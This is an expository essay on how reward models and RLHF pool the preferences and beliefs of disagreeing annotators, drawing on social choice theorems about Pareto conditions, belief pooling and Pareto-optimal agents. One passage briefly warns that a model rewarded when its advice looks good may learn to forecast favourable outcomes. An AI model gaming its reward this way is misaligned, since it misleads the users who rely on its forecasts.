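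This can reverse a ranking. If there are three annotators like Ann for every one like Ben, 55% of the labels favor the Yes victory. The reward model then scores the Yes victory 0.20 above the compromise, even though the victory's average utility is (3 × 1 − 5) / 4 = −0.5.

With more responses, the fitted scores follow a simple rule. Suppose the model can give every response its own score, and that both responses in each pair come from the same distribution D. When the fit is best, the predicted win rate of each response y equals its actual win rate N(y):

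Σ D(y′) · σ(r(y) − r(y′)) = N(y)

The left side rises with r(y), so a response with a higher win rate must have a higher score. Ranking by win rate is a version of the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point each time a voter ranks a rival below it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves the corresponding result for DPO in the limit of infinite data, building on work by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell.

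A ranking by win rate can favor a response that hardly anybody likes much. In one of Shirali and colleagues' examples, a third of users strongly prefer long summaries (worth 4 to them, against 1 for medium and 0 for short), a third prefer short ones just as strongly, and the rest mildly prefer medium. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 4/3, and medium ones have 1. But a random annotator picks medium over either alternative about 50.3% of the time, so medium ranks first.

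The ranking also depends on how often each response appears in the comparison data. In another example, one type of user values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and a second type values them at 3, 9 and 4. Raising the third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% changes the top-ranked response from the second to the first, and collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't correct this. The paper finds the same sensitivity in rewards estimated from a survey of 5,101 people about buying electric cars.

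### When the fitted model breaks unanimity

A ranking by win rate respects unanimous preferences. If everyone values a above b, then everyone is more likely to choose a than b against any given rival, so a has the higher win rate. This holds only if the model can score every response separately, but real reward models have to generalize from features of the text.

*Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models that score each response by a weighted sum of fixed features. It assumes that each annotator ranks all the responses without error, using their own weights. It proves that a model fitted by Bradley–Terry, or with any of a broad family of convex loss functions, can still rank one response above another that every annotator prefers.

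The construction starts with three responses, each with two features: a at (2, 1), b at (1, 1) and c at (0, 0). It adds a near copy of each, with the first feature lower by a tiny amount ε. The copy of c also has a slightly higher second feature, here by ε/2. Suppose three quarters of annotators put a weight of 4 on the second feature and 1 on the first, while the other quarter dislike the first feature and ignore the second. The first group ranks a and its copy at the top and the second group ranks them at the bottom, but everyone prefers the copy of c to c.

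The fit depends mostly on the large differences among a, b and c. Rankings don't show how strong each preference is, so the model spaces these three evenly, which it can do with the first feature alone. The fitted weights are close to 0.76 on the first feature and 0 on the second. The copy of c has less of the first feature, so it scores about 0.76ε below c, even though every annotator prefers the copy.

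This failure may be due to the model's simplicity, since the theorem applies directly only if developers hold the features fixed. A reward model built on a language model also computes its score as a weighted sum of features, but it can usually adjust those features. Still, unanimity can fail in the theorem's setting without any disagreement about facts, so a developer who finds a unanimous preference overridden shouldn't assume that beliefs are the cause. Ge and colleagues also construct a rule for linear rewards that always respects unanimity. When the majority preferences form a ranking that the features can express, the rule returns that ranking.

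### Cycles, and why practice often does better

Majority preferences don't always form a consistent ranking. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B. Then two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is a Condorcet cycle, and no set of scores for the responses can match all three majority preferences.

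Dong, Yu and Pourpart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, connect such cycles to the features a model uses. They split a fitted reward model's excess loss exactly into two parts. The first arises when features are too coarse to tell responses apart, and richer features reduce it. The second arises when no single score can represent the pooled preferences, and richer features increase it because they expose more of the conflicting comparisons. Training the features and scores together is not guaranteed to find the best balance between the two. A more flexible model may therefore avoid the problem Ge and colleagues found but still have the second kind of loss.

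*Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) suggests that reward models work as well as they do, despite these problems, because of how developers collect the data. Usually at most one person labels each pair of responses, so every labeled pair has a clear winner. When this holds, the fitted model gives the highest score to a response that beats all the others (a *Condorcet winner*), if there is one. The model also reproduces the majority ranking when one exists. Where several people label the same pair, developers can get these guarantees by replacing the labels with the majority's choice before fitting. The fitted model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks each response by how many others it beats.

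The explanation is helpful but weaker than it sounds. When one person labels each pair, the "majority" is that one person. If 60% of all annotators prefer a response, the single label will go the other way 40% of the time, and the guarantee will then apply to a label that most annotators disagree with. Clean labels also remove the little information that vote shares contain about how divided people are. On the referendum, a majority vote records that response A won, but not why people preferred it.

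### What annotator identities recover

Most of these difficulties come from pooling the labels of annotators who can't be told apart. The combined labels of three annotators like Ann and one like Ben favor the Yes victory 55% of the time. Four identical annotators who each valued it at 0.20 would produce the same labels. The Yes victory's average utility is −0.5 for the first panel and 0.20 for the second, so no method can determine from anonymous labels whether it beats the compromise on average. Shirali and colleagues prove this for any continuous model of choice with at least two responses and two types of user.

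Knowing which labels came from the same person helps a good deal, even without knowing who the person is. Suppose Ann and Ben each compare the Yes victory with the compromise twice, making independent errors. The same person picks the Yes victory both times in about 27% of cases. With two identical annotators who produced the same overall share, the figure would be 14%. Repeated labels therefore reveal how much people's utilities vary, and Shirali and colleagues use this variance to correct DPO. Write m for the average difference in utility and v for its variance across people. The share of labels a response wins is approximately

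σ(m) + ½ · σ″(m) · v

Standard DPO in effect keeps only the first term. For the Yes victory, m is −2 and v is 9. The first term alone gives 11.9%, and both terms together give 47.9%. The true share is 36.9%, so adding the second term overshoots but cuts the error by more than half.

An exact answer is possible if every type of user labels every pair. On the Bradley–Terry model, σ(x)/σ(−x) = eˣ, so for two annotators

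P(both prefer a) / P(both prefer b) = exp(sum of their utility differences)

Ann and Ben both pick the Yes victory 0.49% of the time and both pick the compromise 26.7% of the time. The log of the ratio of the first rate to the second is −4, the sum of 1 and −5. But this method uses only the pairs on which all annotators agree, about 27% of them here and fewer with more types. Shirali and colleagues prove that no consistent loss function for training a policy directly can use the pairs on which they disagree. Their alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type and average the results, which requires more training and storage.

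Response times might replace annotators' identities. In *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) assume that people decide by accumulating noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold, so stronger preferences lead to faster choices. If everyone has the same threshold, choices and response times together recover the average utility, even from anonymous annotators who label one pair each. The method worked on simulated data and on a dataset of choices between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. Preference datasets for language models don't yet routinely record response times. Assuming a shared threshold also amounts to assuming a shared β, which fixes everyone's weights. If Ben is just hastier than Ann, the method will overstate how strong his preferences are.

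All these methods recover the average of the annotators' Vᵢ. They would move each victory from −0.54 to its true average of −2 and leave the referendum at 0.40, so the pooled scores would favor the referendum over either victory by an even wider margin. To find out that Ann's 0.4 rests on a 90% forecast and Ben's on a 10% one, the developer has to keep their labels separate, have both judge the sure results too, and solve for each person's forecast.

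## Narrower unanimity conditions and the choice of a group belief

A developer who knows that Ann's 0.4 rests on a 90% forecast and Ben's on a 10% forecast can decide whether their agreement should count. Under ex ante Pareto, every agreement counts. Economists have proposed several narrower conditions under which only some do, hoping to make the group's preferences reflect its members' without making one member a dictator. None of these conditions requires the group to prefer the referendum, but they differ considerably on other agreements, and a group that adopts one of them still needs a belief about who would win.

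### Agreement about both facts and values

Mongin tentatively suggested the most cautious repair, which requires the observer to follow a unanimous preference only if people agree on both the ranking of probabilities and the ranking of utilities behind it. Ann and Ben disagree on both, so the group may keep the compromise. The impossibility proof also fails under this principle, and Mongin notes that non-dictatorial ways of pooling then exist.

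Mongin's principle leaves out some agreements that look sound. Suppose a third response advises tossing a coin and giving the winning side its way. Ann and Ben each value the coin toss at 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, so both prefer the compromise. Their agreement doesn't depend on any disputed fact, but the principle excludes it because they rank the two possible results in opposite ways.

### Agreement about the odds

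Gilboa and colleagues require less. They use "lottery" for any prospect whose outcomes have probabilities that everyone agrees on. Their *restricted Pareto condition* applies only to pairs of lotteries: if everyone is indifferent between two of them, so is the group. The coin toss and the compromise are both lotteries in this sense, and the referendum is not. (The published condition covers indifference only, but a version for strict preferences would make the group prefer the compromise to the coin toss.)

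The theorem assumes that the group and all its members maximise subjective expected utility, and that events can be divided as finely as one likes. The restricted condition then holds exactly when

q = v₁p₁ + … + vₙpₙ and U = w₁u₁ + … + wₙuₙ + b

where q is the group's belief, U is its utility, and the v's add up to one. The formula for U is Harsanyi's. The formula for q is linear pooling, which is more surprising because the condition never mentions how the group should form beliefs.

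The proof derives the group's belief from two bets on an event E to which everyone gives a probability of one half. One bet yields x if E happens and y otherwise, and the other yields the reverse, where x and y are outcomes chosen so that the group does not rank them equally. Everyone is indifferent between the bets, whatever they think of x and y, so the group must be indifferent too. Because it prefers one outcome to the other, it must also give E a probability of one half.

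Now suppose that each person considered two events F and G equally likely, but the group considered F more likely. Since events can be divided finely, there is an event whose probability, for each person and for the group, is the average of their probabilities for F and for "not G". This average is one half for every individual but more than one half for the group, which the first step rules out. The group's probability for an event therefore depends only on the list of individual probabilities. A similar argument shows that it depends on them linearly. For the utilities, events with agreed probabilities serve as objective chances, so Harsanyi's theorem applies to the prospects built from them.

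The two sets of weights are separate, so a group can trust Ann's forecasts more and still give Ben's values more weight. The theorem allows negative weights or a dictator, but Gilboa and colleagues point to stronger conditions that exclude them. Equal weights in both sets give the simple averaging described earlier, which keeps the compromise.

### Agreement that some shared belief could support

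The restricted condition ignores many ordinary agreements between people whose forecasts differ. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, give the example of Agnes, who has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 90% chance of success but won't risk her own money. Barry puts the chance at 30% and offers to put up the $1 million in return for half the profit. He expects to gain 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = $0.8 million. Both would want the deal under either person's forecast.

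*No-betting Pareto* counts such agreements. Under this condition, one option dominates another if everyone affected prefers it given their own beliefs, and if some single belief would lead all of them to prefer it. The referendum example fails the second requirement because Ann prefers the option only if the chance of Yes is above 5/6, and Ben only if it is below 1/6.

We can check whether a suitable shared belief exists without knowing what anyone believes. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler prove that one exists exactly when, for every way of weighting the people affected, the weighted sum of their utilities is higher under the new option in at least one state. The referendum fails this test because, with equal weights, Ann and Ben's utilities total −4 in both states, against 0 under the compromise.

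The result follows from applying the minimax theorem to a game between two players. One picks a state, the other picks a person, and the first player wins whatever that person gains from the change in that state. A shared belief is a way for the first player to randomise over states, and a set of weights is a way for the second to randomise over people. By the theorem, the first player can guarantee a positive average exactly when, for every set of weights, the weighted gain is positive in some state. Because this condition covers all possible weights, it doesn't matter how anyone scales Ann's utilities against Ben's.

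Despite its name, the condition can also exclude an agreement to avoid a gamble. In the earlier example of the father paying for his children's studies, each child prefers the two shorter degrees only if they think their own chance of winning the doctorate is below 3/8. The two chances add up to one, so the children could not both prefer the shorter degrees if they shared a belief.

A more serious problem is that a small chance of a shared benefit can make a spurious agreement pass the test. Suppose Ann and Ben both think there is a 1% chance that the campaign will lead to a settlement worth 1 to each of them. Ann now gives a Yes win 89% and a No win 10%, and Ben the reverse. The referendum is still worth 0.40 to each, and it passes the test because both would favour it if they were certain of the settlement. But a group that weights them equally and also gives the settlement a 1% chance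 values the referendum at 0.01 × 1 − 0.99 × 2 = −1.97. If no-betting Pareto were a binding rule for a group with one belief and one set of weights, much of the old conflict would return. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler use it only to ask whether a particular unanimous preference is persuasive, and don't give society a complete ranking.

*Belief-Consistent-Pareto Dominance* (Qu, 2017) tightens the test by requiring the shared belief to match any probability on which everyone already agrees. In its example, Alice and Bob bet on the filling of a pillow. They agree that there is a 10% chance of goose down, in which case each gains $30. Otherwise it contains feather or polyester, and whoever guessed wrong loses $100 while the other gains $10. Each is 80% sure of winning and 10% sure of losing, so each expects to gain $1. The bet passes the original test because they could both expect to gain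 under a shared belief that gives goose down a 70% chance. At the agreed 10%, their combined expected gain is 0.1 × 60 − 0.9 × 90 = −$75, so at least one of them must expect to lose.

This also deals with the settlement if Ann and Ben give it exactly the same probability. If Ann says 1% and Ben says 2%, there is no agreed probability to respect, and the referendum passes again. Qu's version also requires someone to find out what people believe, which the original does not.

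### Is it paternalistic to discount an agreement?

Qu says such a test is meant to justify benevolent paternalism. The charge of paternalism is strongest here, because Ann and Ben are rational adults and the developer is proposing to disregard what they both want.

The no-betting test is easier to defend against this objection than an official's decision to stop a duel, because it needs no rival forecast. It shows only that no single forecast would make the referendum attractive to both Ann and Ben, so if there is a correct probability, at least one of them is relying on a wrong one. The test also takes their values as given. If the referendum fails the test, the developer loses one reason for choosing it but may still have others.

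Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler keep the test permissive because they want to depart as little as possible from the ordinary Pareto principle. They even allow the shared belief to lie outside the range of people's actual beliefs, reasoning that if each person may be wrong, they may all be wrong in the same direction. Other economists require an option to do well under every belief held by anyone involved, or under every mixture of those beliefs. Qu objects that such criteria would block many more trades and might depress economic activity.

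### Agreement about values, with a range of beliefs

The remaining approach starts from shared values. In *Robust Social Decisions*, Danan, Gajdos and colleagues (2016) study people who each have a set of probabilities instead of a single one, as in Bewley's theory. Besides the full Pareto condition, applied earlier to Ann and Ben, they propose a *common-taste* Pareto condition, which applies only when everyone ranks the relevant outcomes, and all lotteries over them, the same way.

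Ann and Ben rank the two victories in opposite order, so the common-taste condition does not apply to the referendum. It does apply to the earlier budget scheme, which both accept because they want the same result, although they disagree about the odds.

The condition holds exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of the individual utilities and every belief in the group's set is a weighted average of individual beliefs. Ann and Ben's group could therefore use any set of probabilities between 10% and 90%. With equal weights, the compromise beats the referendum throughout that range. If Ann had 95% of the weight, the referendum would be worth 0.16 at a forecast of 90% and −4.16 at 10%, so a group with both forecasts in its set could not rank the two options. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) notes that the belief-neutral criterion of Brunnermeier and others, a special case of this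 framework, also leaves some policies unranked. A reward model has to score every response, so a developer would need a further rule, such as scoring each response by its lowest expected utility over the set.

Danan and colleagues' condition puts an upper limit on the group's set of beliefs but no lower limit. In *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, Kurata and Nakamura add a lower limit by also respecting people's refusals to endorse an option. If people have the same tastes and none of them judges a to be at least as good as b, the group must not judge it so either.

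Their example is a reform that gives two politicians 30 if it goes well and −70 if it goes badly, so it breaks even at a 70% chance of success. One politician considers chances from 60% to 80% possible, and the other from 20% to 30%. Neither judges the reform at least as good as the status quo. A group that believed only in 80% would satisfy Danan and colleagues' condition and still endorse the reform. Kurata and Nakamura prove that, for every way of picking one belief from each person's set, the group's set must contain some weighted average of the beliefs picked. In this example, the group's set must include at least one probability between 30% and 60%. If both politicians considered the whole range from 20% to 80% possible, the group would have to include all of it, so it could not settle on a single forecast.

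A companion paper, *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (Kurata and Nakamura, 2026), proves a similar result for people who know the odds but are unsure of their own tastes. Each combination of the utilities they find plausible must be reflected in some group utility. Both results suggest that annotators' indecision is worth recording, and a forced choice between two responses discards it.

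The table applies the four main conditions to Ann and Ben's agreements. "Yes" means that the condition counts the agreement.

| What Ann and Ben both prefer | Mongin's principle | Restricted Pareto | No-betting Pareto | Common-taste Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referendum to compromise | No | No | No | No |
| Compromise to coin toss | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Budget scheme to no scheme | No | No | Yes | Yes |
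| Referendum with a 1% chance of a settlement to compromise | No | No | Yes | No |

Restricted Pareto does better on the third row than the table suggests. It leads to linear pooling, and if the belief weights are not negative, the group's forecast lies between Ann's and Ben's, so the group still accepts the budget scheme.

### Two people who agree and are both wrong

All four conditions count an agreement when people share both the relevant probabilities and the relevant values. Mongin found a counterexample even in this case, which seems the safest.

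Suppose two people each draw a ball from an urn in which 10% of the balls are white and the rest are black, then put it back. Each sees only their own ball. An observer who sees neither ball asks both people how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even, meaning zero or two. Someone who drew a black ball will say 90%, because the number is even if the other ball is also black. Someone who drew a white ball will say 10%, because the other ball would also have to be white.

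Both say 10%, so linear pooling, which takes a weighted average, gives 10% whatever the weights. But the observer can work out that each must have drawn a white ball, so the number of white balls is two and the right probability is 100%.

This counts against the unanimity conditions as well as against averaging. If both people value a prize equally, both would rather bet on an odd number than on an even one to win it. They agree on the probabilities and on the prize, so even Mongin's cautious principle requires the observer to bet on odd. More generally, Mongin proves that a group which maximises expected utility and follows his principle must accept any unanimous judgment that one event is more likely than its opposite. This is because, when everyone's utility is 1 for the prize and 0 for no prize, the value of a bet is the probability of winning it, so following people's preferences between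 bets means following their probabilities. Mongin gave up his own repair for this reason.

The example works only if the two people have private evidence, the observer learns about it only through their stated probabilities, and the two do not talk to each other. If each heard the other's answer, both would realise that two white balls had been drawn and change their answer to 100%. Annotators who label the same prompt separately cannot correct each other this way.

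In this situation, which Mongin and Pivato call *complementary ignorance*, people agree only because each lacks evidence the other has. In their example, a card is drawn from a deck with one joker. Alice privately learns that the card isn't black, and Bob privately learns that it isn't red. Each thinks there is a 4% chance that it is the joker, so both would rather bet on an ordinary card. But their combined evidence proves that it is the joker. Since Alice and Bob give the joker the same probability, Restricted Pareto requires the group to bet on an ordinary card and lose.

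A defender of linear pooling can reply that it is meant for *prior* beliefs, which people hold before they receive private evidence. Mongin and Pivato answer that the line between prior and revised beliefs is partly a convention, because a prior already reflects earlier evidence. In practice, people have nearly always revised the beliefs that matter. Pivato and Tchouante add that an observer who knows people's beliefs well enough to apply the restricted condition can already see what each person has ruled out, and so has no excuse for ignoring it. They also give an example in which the observer happens to share the misleading probability, so requiring the observer's agreement as well doesn't help.

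Averaging can go wrong even when the evidence is inconclusive. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, study people's failure to see that two weak signs of a rare event are together strong evidence for it. Suppose 1% of patients get a side effect, and two annotators have each seen a different piece of evidence that is twenty times as likely in patients who will get it as in those who won't. Each annotator puts the chance at about 17%, so any average of their estimates is also about 17%. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the outcome, the correct probability is about 80%.

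### Ways of pooling beliefs

Linear pooling has a second weakness. When new evidence becomes public, the group's belief depends on whether it pools before or after taking that evidence into account. Suppose Ann gives Yes a 90% chance of having the majority, Ben gives it 10%, and a poll comes out with a result that is four times as likely if Yes has the majority as if it does not. If the group averages the forecasts first, it starts at 50% and moves to 80%. If Ann and Ben revise their own forecasts first, they move to about 97% and 31%, which average 64%.

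*Geometric pooling* avoids this. The group multiplies together the individuals' probabilities for each state, each raised to the power of that person's weight, and then rescales the results to add up to one:

q(s) ∝ p₁(s)^v₁ × … × pₙ(s)^vₙ

With two states and equal weights, geometric pooling takes the square root of the product of the two people's odds. Ann's odds of 9 to 1 and Ben's of 1 to 9 give even odds, and the poll turns these into 4 to 1, or 80%, whether the group pools before or after updating on the poll. Linear and geometric pooling both give 50% before the poll only because Ann's and Ben's forecasts are symmetric around 50%. If Ben said 50% instead of 10%, linear pooling would give 70% and geometric pooling 75%.

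Dietrich proves that a fully Bayesian group, whose preferences follow expected utility and change by Bayesian updating, must combine values linearly and beliefs geometrically if its method of pooling is continuous and meets a minimal Pareto condition. In *Groupthink*, Russell and Hawthorne, with Lara Buchak, also start from the requirement that a group update like an individual. They compare geometric averaging with rules that use fixed prior probabilities.

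The right weights depend on who sees the evidence. A public poll multiplies everyone's odds by four, so the weights must add up to one for the group's odds to quadruple too. If only Ann sees the poll and the group is to learn everything she learns, her weight alone must be one. The Paris School of Economics, summarizing Dietrich's work on Bayesian groups, likewise explains that different versions of group Bayesianism constrain the weights differently.

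Geometric pooling gives the right answer in the joker example. Alice gives the black cards zero probability and Bob gives the red cards zero, so multiplying their probabilities leaves only the joker. It also gives the right answer in the urn example if the group pools probabilities for the four possible pairs of draws. If the group pools only the probabilities of "even" and "odd", the result is 10%, the same as with linear pooling. The answer can therefore depend on how finely the states are described. Another danger is that one annotator who wrongly gives a state zero probability can make the whole group rule it out.

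Pooling the evidence itself is better when one can do it. If Ann and Ben began with the same prior and then saw independent evidence, the correct odds are

odds for the group = (Ann's odds × Ben's odds) / prior odds

The formula divides by the prior odds because each person's odds already include the prior, which should count only once. For Ann and Ben the numerator is 9 × 1/9 = 1, so the group's belief depends only on the prior. If the prior was 50%, their evidence cancels out and the group should stay at 50%. If it was 10%, Ben's evidence favours neither side, and the group should adopt Ann's 90%. If it was 20%, the group should believe 80%. No rule that uses only the two final forecasts can get all three cases right.

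The formula is a kind of geometric pooling, with a weight of one for each person and minus one for the prior. *Support for Geometric Pooling* shows that, with a common prior and under certain further assumptions, pooling agrees with Bayesian learning if and only if it is geometric, and that linear pooling can agree with it only in trivial cases. But the formula fails if Ann and Ben read the same newspaper, because it then counts the newspaper twice. It also requires dividing by a common prior, which people may not have.

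None of this affects the referendum if Ann and Ben have equal weight, since its pooled value is then the same at any forecast, but it does matter for options they value alike. Suppose the town could prepare for a Yes victory, and preparing is worth 1 to each of them if Yes wins and −2 if it doesn't. The group should prepare if the chance of Yes is above two thirds. With equal weights, either kind of averaging gives 50%, so the group would not prepare, while pooling the evidence from a 20% prior gives 80%, so it would.

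### Deriving the values without fixing the belief

If the right belief depends so much on who knows what, it seems strange to derive it from a unanimity condition. Pivato and Tchouante distinguish the ethical problem of how to weigh people's interests from the epistemic problem of what to believe, and they see no reason why one theorem should solve both.

Mongin and Pivato's Theorem 2 separates them by distinguishing two sources of uncertainty. Call one *s*, for example who would win the vote, and the other *o*, for example how a coin lands. The theorem assumes that:

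- each individual ranks prospects consistently with respect to both sources, and learning about one source doesn't change how they rank prospects that depend only on the other;
- the group does the same and satisfies ex post Pareto;
- the group follows unanimous preferences between prospects when s is settled and only o remains uncertain.

It follows that the group and all the individuals maximise expected utility and share the same probabilities for o. The group's value for a prospect is

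W(a) = Σₛ Σₒ p(s) · q(o) · [r₁u₁ + … + rₙuₙ]

where the r's are fixed positive weights, each uᵢ is person i's utility from a in that combination of s and o, q is the shared belief about the coin, and p is the group's own belief about the vote. Individuals can have any beliefs they like about the vote, and nothing connects p to them.

So Ann and Ben's group must respect their preference for the compromise over the coin toss, and must weigh their utilities in the same way whoever has the majority. It doesn't have to respect their preference for the referendum. Going any further towards ex ante Pareto would bring back the old conflict. If the group had to follow unanimous preferences when only the vote was uncertain, all the individuals would have to share its belief about the vote.

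Mongin and Pivato don't claim to have solved complementary ignorance. Their theorem doesn't force a wrong answer, the way linear pooling does with the joker, but it hardly restricts the group's belief. It would allow the group to give Yes a 3% chance when Ann and Ben both said 90% and nobody had any evidence to the contrary.

The theorem assumes that there are two such sources. Pivato and Tchouante find agreed odds within ordinary uncertainty, using an idea from Henri Poincaré's explanation of roulette wheels. Suppose Ann and Ben are predicting tomorrow's exact temperature, expressed as a number x between 0 and 1. Ann expects a warm day, and her probability density is 2x. Ben expects a cold one, and his is 2(1 − x). Ann thinks there is a 45% chance that the first decimal digit is even, and Ben thinks 55%. For the second digit their figures are 49.5% and 50.5%, and for the third, 49.95% and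 50.05%. However much they disagree about the temperature, their probabilities for later digits become arbitrarily close.

Their first theorem applies a weak Pareto condition to sequences of prospects that depend on events of this kind. If everyone prefers one sequence to another in the limit, the group must not have the opposite preference in the limit. If there are two lotteries that everyone ranks the same way, the group satisfies this condition exactly when its utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities, where some weights may be zero. The theorem doesn't constrain the group's beliefs, and it applies to many people who don't maximise expected utility, including cautious people with a set of probabilities. It also largely avoids complementary ignorance, because private evidence that may change what Ann expects of the weather barely changes her odds for the distant digits.

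A separate theorem about beliefs applies Pareto only to prospects with the same two possible outcomes, which everyone ranks alike. If everyone maximises expected utility, the group's belief must then be a weighted average of theirs, which is linear pooling again. The urn example is a counterexample to linear pooling, since both people in it choose between bets on a shared prize. But because Pivato and Tchouante keep the two theorems separate, a developer can accept the first and reject this one.

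### Using the AI system's own forecasts

Once the group's belief no longer has to depend on the annotators' beliefs, the system's own forecast could serve as the group's belief, as Pitis and the LessWrong post on Harsanyi's theorem suggested. Mongin and Pivato's second theorem gives this suggestion a better justification than either source had. A developer could estimate Ann's and Ben's utilities, fix the weights, and take the probability of a Yes win from whatever source forecasts votes best.

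This is attractive because a system can read the polls, while an annotator may have to guess in two minutes. The system's forecasts are also explicit, so people can check them against results. The system can still use the annotators' forecasts as evidence. Mongin makes the same point about the ex post approach in general. An observer who sets aside people's preferences as a guide to what to do can still learn about the world from them, as the urn example shows.

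Using the system's own forecast also carries risks. If the system learned its forecast partly from people like Ann and Ben, combining it with theirs counts the same evidence twice. A single mistaken forecast would affect every user who asked a related question, whereas the errors of many annotators may partly cancel. A forecast from the same training as the advice needs separate checking, because a model rewarded when its advice looks good may learn to forecast that the advice will turn out well.

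The charge of paternalism is stronger when people agree about the facts as well as the values. In the referendum, the developer sets aside an agreement that no belief could support. But suppose Ann and Ben both want the town to prepare for a Yes victory and both think Yes has an 80% chance, while the system uses a probability of 40%. Following the system would then mean overruling them on the facts alone. Qu argues that the usual case for intervening rests on conflicting beliefs, and that a society without superior information should accept a probability on which everyone agrees.

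The exception for superior information is the important part. Someone who has heard from both Alice and Bob knows that the card is the joker, so it would be absurd to defer to their shared 4%. A system that has seen a reliable poll Ann and Ben missed need not defer to their 80% either, and can show them the poll. If it only has a different hunch, their 80% should stand. When the person asking will bear the consequences, the system can give its forecast, explain its basis, and leave the decision to them.

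## Letting each annotator's weight depend on their predictions

None of the narrower conditions requires a group to follow Ann and Ben when they both prefer the referendum. A developer who thinks the group should follow them can keep the full ex ante Pareto condition and give up fixed weights instead. Each person's weight then depends on which state occurs, with more weight going to those who gave that state a higher probability.

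### Weights that vary with the state

Mongin and Pivato set out this approach in their Theorem 1. It has the same two sources of uncertainty as their Theorem 2, the vote (*s*) and the coin (*o*), and makes the same assumptions about individuals. The group must follow every unanimous preference between prospects, and its ranking of prospects that depend only on the vote must be the same however the coin lands. But its ranking of outcomes may depend on whether Yes or No has the majority.

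It follows that everyone has the same probabilities for the coin, and that the group scores an outcome x in state s by

p₁(s)u₁(x) + … + pₙ(s)uₙ(x)

where the scale of each uᵢ already includes that person's starting weight. To value a prospect before the vote, the group adds up these scores over the states, which gives the sum of everyone's subjective expected utilities. Ex ante Pareto therefore holds, and so does ex post Pareto, since everyone has a positive weight in every state.

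For Ann and Ben, the formula gives the four-number table from the impossibility proof, in which a Yes victory scores 0.4 if Yes has the majority and −4.4 if No does. The group has no belief about the vote, but it gives each side of a coin probability 0.5. Tossing a coin to decide between Yes and No therefore scores 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × (−4.4) = −2 whichever side has the majority, so the group prefers the compromise, as Ann and Ben both do.

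*A theorem for Bayesian group decisions* (2011) derives a similar sum without assuming the Pareto principle. It imposes an independence condition on how the group responds to its members' expected utilities, and concludes that the group's value for an option is a weighted average of those utilities, with weights the group has to choose.

Some dependence on the state is easy to accept. In their survey chapter, Mongin and Pivato imagine a greenhouse effect so extreme that it nearly destroys life on earth. An observer might then no longer care how income is distributed, so the state changes how much the outcome matters. The dependence in Theorem 1 is much harder to justify, because the state changes whose view of the outcome matters.

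### A bet on the colour of a cake

Critch and Russell apply the idea to an agent that repeatedly acts and observes what happens. The agent serves several people, called principals, who each have their own utility function and beliefs about how the environment works. The principals choose the agent's policy together in advance and want it to be Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better for one of them without being worse for another, when each judges by their own beliefs.

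In their example, a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure that it is red and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects a value of 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 0 = 27. An equal split would give each of them 20.

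No robot that maximises a sum of their utilities with fixed weights can match this. The table shows what happens at each weight on Alice's utility, with the rest on Bob's.

| Alice's weight | What the robot does | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | Gives Bob the cake | 0 | 30 |
| Exactly 1/3 | Gives Bob the cake or splits it | At most 20 | At least 20 |
| Between 1/3 and 2/3 | Splits the cake | 20 | 20 |
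| Exactly 2/3 | Gives Alice the cake or splits it | At least 20 | At most 20 |
| Above 2/3 | Gives Alice the cake | 30 | 0 |

At a weight of exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two actions tie, so the person with more weight can expect anything from 20 to 30, depending on how the robot breaks ties. At every weight, someone expects no more than 20. The robot can reproduce the bet only if giving the whole cake to one person and giving it to the other are both optimal. With fixed weights, those two actions tie only when the weights are equal, and then each scores 15 while splitting the cake scores 20.

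### The rule for a Pareto-optimal agent

Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal agent must choose, at each step, the action that maximises

Σᵢ wᵢ · Pᵢ(observations so far) · Eᵢ[Uᵢ | history, action]

Here wᵢ is principal i's starting weight, Pᵢ is the probability principal i assigned to the observations given the agent's actions, and Eᵢ is the expectation under principal i's beliefs, updated on the history. So the agent uses Alice's beliefs to judge what is good for her, and multiplies her starting weight by the probability she assigned to what it has observed.

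If Alice and Bob start with equal weights, a red cake leaves their weights in the ratio 0.9 to 0.1. Giving Alice the cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to Bob scores 3. If each had been only 60% sure of their colour, a red cake would have given Alice 60% of the weight. Giving her the cake would have scored only 18, so the robot would have split it. Each of them would also have expected only 18 from the bet, compared with 20 from splitting the cake, so neither would have wanted to bet.

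The proof has three steps:

1. The agent can choose at random between policies at the start, so the pairs of expected utilities that it can achieve form a convex shape. Any Pareto-optimal policy lies on the edge of this shape and maximises some weighted sum w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂].
2. This sum is also the expected payoff of an imaginary decision-maker who tosses a weighted coin to settle whose outlook is correct. If it picks Alice, the world works as she believes and her utility is the one to maximise. If it picks Bob, the same goes for his.
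3. The imaginary decision-maker does not see the coin, and learns about it only from observations. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each outlook is multiplied by the probability which that outlook gave to the observations. These updated probabilities, up to a common factor, are the new weights.

If the principals share their beliefs, they give every observation the same probability. The weights stay in their original ratio, and Harsanyi's formula returns.

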